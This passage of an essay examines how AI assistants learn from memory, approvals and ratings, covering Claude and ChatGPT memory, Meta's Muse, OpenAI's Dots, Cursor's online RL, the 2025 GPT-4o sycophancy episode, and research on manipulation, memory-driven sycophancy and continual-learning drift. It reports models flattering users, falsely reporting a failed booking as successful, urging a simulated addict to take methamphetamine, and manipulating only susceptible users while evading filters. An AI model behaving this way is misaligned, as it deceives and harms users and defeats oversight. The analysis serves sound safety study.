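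A memory can remain readable after the evidence for it is gone. In Claude's older system, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from memory. In the current system, the memory stays until the user deletes it separately. If a memory file records that a user likes short emails, and she has deleted the chats it came from, no one can check that record against what she wrote.

Storing more memories doesn't guarantee better results. Illingworth cites an Anthropic report in which two models played the video game *Pokémon Red*. One kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while the other kept nine files and won four badges. They were different models, so the number of files may not explain the gap.

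Neither company's help page describes changing the model's weights for one person. OpenAI may use chats and memories to train models for everyone if the user's settings allow it, but by default it doesn't do this with content from its business and education plans.

### Agents that act on what they remember

Personal agents act without being asked, using what they have learned about the user. Meta launched one, Muse, in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can act on details that a person mentioned only once, such as her friends' dietary restrictions when she is planning a dinner party. One mention is usually enough to establish an allergy, but it is weak evidence of a taste.

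Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, and it shows users a record of what it has done and plans to do. Users can also tell it to forget specific things. They can customise how it communicates, which lets them state some preferences directly (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026).

OpenAI launched its own agents, Dots, the same month. The Japanese version of its announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes them as learning continuously from feedback and picking up the user's preferences, way of thinking and standards for work. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier and starts a refund request once she approves.

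Meta says that Muse keeps a person's data on a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud. It doesn't say in what form Muse stores what it learns, and it doesn't mention training separate weights for each user. OpenAI's phrase about Dots learning from feedback could describe either stored notes or training.

Requests for approval could give such agents a lot of evidence about what a user wants, since each one pairs a specific proposal with a yes or no. But an approval is no evidence if the user didn't read the proposal.

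### Training on accepted suggestions

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how Cursor, an AI code editor, updates the weights of its autocomplete model, Tab, based on whether programmers accept Tab's suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

To explain the method, Cursor uses a simple reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

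0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when the estimated chance of acceptance is at least 25%. For the Minecraft assistant, the equivalent threshold was 50% because the penalty for a wrong block equaled the reward for a right one. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated than this.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities to make suggestions stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

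Cursor's training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so the company has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours per cycle. At 400 million requests a day, between 25 and 33 million requests arrive in that time. A programmer who made 1,000 requests a day would need almost 70 years to make 25 million. Cursor's results therefore show that reactions from very many people can improve a shared model within hours, but not that one programmer's reactions could train a personal one.

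Acceptance is also a better signal in programming than in most other work, because the programmer can see the suggestion and usually wants the code to run. But she accepts it within seconds, and a bug may not appear until weeks later.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that it had trained on a less reliable signal. The update made the model strikingly sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and noticed a problem by 27 April. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

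In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company also reported behaviour worse than flattery, with the model validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

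A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 0.2 less than an honest one on the main reward and 0.3 more on users' ratings. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, training favours flattery when

0.3w > 0.2(1 − w)

which is true when w is above 0.4. At 0.35, the honest answer still wins, and a developer who looked only at the model's answers might think the ratings had done no harm. At 0.45, the flattering answer wins. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

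Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the new model gave good results, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. None of the tests it used to decide on releases specifically measured sycophancy. The user trial was no substitute for such a test, because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery.

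Afterwards, OpenAI said it would block a release over problems with behaviour even if the numbers looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new models early and comment on them.

No individual user's ratings caused the problem. Everyone got the same updated model, including people who had never rated an answer and people who had complained about flattery.

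### Approval in place of the person's interest

In CIRL, a person's ratings are evidence about her hidden reward, but training an assistant on them makes the ratings themselves the goal. Armstrong expected this flaw in most proposals for learning values.

Suppose a person asks for an opinion on a business plan that has a serious flaw. The numbers are again invented:

| Answer | Chance of a thumbs up | Value to her |
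|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 50% | 1 |
| Praises the plan | 70% | −1 |

A model trained on users' ratings learns to praise their plans. An assistant that maximised the user's reward would first estimate how informative the ratings are. If users approve of praise 70% of the time whether their plan is good or bad, a thumbs up after praise gives no evidence of whether the plan is good or whether the answer helped.

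In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people approve of answers that may harm them. Across 11 models, AI systems endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received sycophantic answers about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, so a developer who tracked satisfaction, trust and return visits would have seen all three improve.

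### Manipulation of a few users

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small open models on ratings from simulated users in several kinds of conversation, including booking help and therapy-style chats. Some models learned to report that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. One told a simulated user, a recovering addict, to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through the week.

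In further experiments, only 2% of the simulated users would reward manipulation. The models learned to recognise these users from what they said, manipulated them, and behaved properly with almost everyone else. This happens because a model can adapt its behaviour to the conversation. Manipulating everyone would lower its ratings from most users, but manipulating only the susceptible ones raises the ratings they give without changing anyone else's.

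This pattern is hard to detect by sampling conversations or tracking average approval. If 2% of users are susceptible and a tester reads conversations with 100 random users, there is a 13% chance that the sample includes no susceptible users. If manipulation raised approval among the 2% from 50% to 90%, overall approval would rise by only 0.8 points, which could look like a modest general improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often missed the behaviour.

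Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety training into the process and using another language model to filter out bad conversations. Each remedy helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation that it didn't catch.

The experiments show that averaging over many users doesn't protect against manipulation. They don't show how many real people would reward it, because the researchers designed some of the simulated users to do so. Training on one person's approval wouldn't remove the problem either. If she were susceptible, every rating she gave would push her assistant in the same direction, and there would be no other users whose reactions could reveal the problem. The assistant might also change what she wants, which again raises the question of whether her earlier or later preferences should count.

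### Memory and sycophancy

An assistant can become more sycophantic towards one person without any change to its weights. In its second account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and compared models' answers with and without this context. They measured separately whether the models agreed too readily and whether they adopted the user's viewpoint.

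Models generally agreed more when they had context about the user. A stored profile produced the largest increases, including a reported 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 4 Scout agreed 15% more even with artificial context unrelated to the user, so part of the effect may come from long context rather than personal knowledge. Models adopted the user's viewpoint more only when they could infer it accurately from the conversations. Better inference about a person can therefore make this kind of sycophancy worse.

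*PersistBench* (2026) tests whether stored memories reinforce a user's biases and whether they affect answers on unrelated subjects. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 97% for bias reinforcement and 53% for unrelated subjects. The test cases are meant to expose failures, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often failures occur in ordinary chats.

In a long conversation, a user can also repeat an objection until the model gives in. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn, Free-form Conversations* (2025) tested 17 models under this pressure. Larger models and those trained to reason resisted better, while training on human preferences tended to make models give in sooner.

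This result is difficult for an assistant that learns from corrections, because a user who says for the third time that an answer is wrong may be providing evidence or only applying pressure. If the answer is about how long her emails should be, she is the authority and the assistant should defer at once. If it is about whether her contract allows her to cancel, repeating herself adds almost nothing to her first objection. The assistant therefore needs to distinguish what she wants from what is true, since her replies can settle the first but usually not the second.

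These studies all used models older than the current leading models, and none followed real users for months. They support the claim that memory can increase sycophancy, but they are not enough to estimate how much it does so in today's products.

### The dispute over lasting updates

If a shared model can go wrong after a few days of ratings, a model that keeps changing after release might go wrong in ways that nobody tests for. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of the 2026 series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, argues that the danger depends largely on how bounded and legible the updates are. An update is bounded if it can't move the system arbitrarily far from the version the developer tested, and legible if people can read what has changed. Text updates are usually more bounded and more legible than weight updates, although some weight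 updates may be interpretable.

The post predicts that an assistant's values will drift, partly because the developer loses control of the training material. Before release, the developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour, but afterwards the assistant learns from whatever work people give it. The post compares this to people becoming less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or better at manipulation when they work in sales. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to do a simulated student's homework without obvious signs that an AI had written it.

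An assistant might also revise its own goals. When goals such as helpfulness and honesty conflict, it may rank one above the other. An assistant without memory loses this ranking when the chat ends, but a continual learner can keep it. For example, if a user dislikes bad news, the assistant might save a note to keep her happy and then apply it to her medical questions.

A model can also drift in a third way, through memory shared by many copies, because one copy's conclusions can influence the others. Keeping each user's memory separate would largely prevent this, but it wouldn't prevent the other two kinds of drift.

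Tests before release also become less informative. Testers can give a model an artificial memory, but the post argues that months of events that build on one another are hard to imitate. They could instead test the assistant at intervals after release, but this would be expensive. If each person had separate weights, a company with a million users would have a million models to test. Stephanie Chan's keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, looks for solutions in research on catastrophic forgetting and in the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's picture of beliefs as a connected web. In that picture, revising one belief can require changing others, so testers would need to check more than the lesson the user taught.

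The post expresses hope that companies won't release assistants with unbounded updates to the public, and describes such releases as somewhat unlikely. It predicts that readable updates will be enough for most work, but that open models with unbounded updates will appear once continual learning is widespread. A large gap in ability could then lead companies to follow. The post also suggests repeating some training in good character whenever a system's weights change, perhaps daily. One weakness of text is that anyone, including the agent, can copy a file more easily than a set of weights.

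Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, argues for a "guardian angel", a language model that emulates a single user's personality, values and preferences. The user would decide what is worth doing, and many copies of the model would do it to a higher standard than she could. Gwern thinks this would reduce the principal–agent problem, because the agent would share her goals. The model could also screen her messages for manipulation and fraud, and it should reject an attacker's instructions if she would find them absurd.

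Gwern doesn't think prompts and stored text can achieve this with frozen weights. The proposal relies on dynamic evaluation, in which the model updates its weights as it reads, and on the model actively asking the user questions. Gwern rates the idea only as "possible" and says it wouldn't solve the larger problems of AI alignment.

The proposal faces two problems from earlier sections. A model that copies her preferences as its own could make the same mistake as the robot that wants coffee for itself. More seriously, producing an improved version of what she would have written requires information about which features of her writing are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this can't be inferred from her behaviour alone. If she is curt with clients when she is tired, a faithful emulation will be curt too. Improving on it needs some evidence beyond her behaviour that she would rather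 be polite.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also lists benefits of continual learning. A developer could quickly retrain an assistant that behaves badly in a new situation, which might work better than adding another line to its instructions. An honest assistant that remembers what it did could explain its past decisions more fully.

For a preference that a person can state, such as a liking for short emails, the evidence favours storing it as text. Learning through the context worked better than learning through the weights in experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues, and a user can find and delete a sentence. Gwern's case for weight updates is stronger for tastes that are hard to put into words, such as what makes a paragraph sound like the user. No one has yet shown with real users over months that weight updates capture such tastes better, or that they do so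 without changing the assistant's other behaviour. A limit on drift may exclude unusual tastes along with harmful ones.

Nor does readable text prevent bad lessons, as Illingworth's forgotten rule showed. It only makes them easier to remove once somebody looks.

### Consent and privacy

People often don't choose what an assistant learns about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries donated by 80 people and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked. About 28% of the entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information about the user. 84% had a direct basis in what the user had said, so most of the concern is about consent, not accuracy. Tech Times UK reported on the study in *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026).

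Defaults matter because many people never change them. Anthropic turns memory on by default for individual Claude users and off for organisations. Claude doesn't save information about health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in, after which she sees a notice each time it does. This makes the assistant less useful at first to someone with a gluten allergy, who has to mention the allergy again or opt in.

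Agents need broader access than chatbots. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that some experts worry about Muse's effect on privacy. Meta says it doesn't share conversations or data from the virtual machine with its advertising systems, and that users can opt out of having their interactions train its models. It also plans a version that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds. Encryption would keep Meta from reading the user's data, but the agent could still draw unwanted conclusions from it.

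### Lessons that affect other people

CIRL has one person and one reward. Other people's interests count only as far as she cares about them, so an assistant that served her perfectly could still treat everyone else badly.

An assistant's memory of a user can include information about other people. Muse can remember which of a user's friends avoid gluten, and Claude can remember how her manager likes to receive updates. If she connects her Gmail account, ChatGPT can draw on emails that others wrote to her. She can agree to this, but her friends and colleagues haven't, and they have no setting to change. According to OpenAI, disconnecting the account doesn't delete old conversations that used those emails.

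Anthropic says Claude's memory never stores government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history, immigration status or anything that breaks its usage policy, even if the user asks. These limits are easier to enforce when memories are stored as text, because software can check each item before saving it. A weight update has no separate items to check, and a harmful lesson might be spread over hundreds of harmless-looking replies.

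The harder cases involve behaviour rather than information. The simulated student who wanted undetectable homework would probably have rated the agent highly, while the harm fell on the teacher and other students. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, part of the harm from the flattery fell on the other person in the quarrel. That person never spoke to the model, so no correction from the user could have represented their interests.

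A user should be able to teach her assistant to send clients two paragraphs instead of four. But if she deletes a warning about a product defect from every email, those edits look much like edits for length. An assistant that learns only from her will infer that she likes short emails or dislikes warnings, and it could then leave out warnings she would have kept. Whether it may learn to omit them at all depends on what clients are owed, which it can't learn from her edits. The developer has to set that limit in advance, as Anthropic does for immigration status, or require the assistant to raise the matter with her each time.
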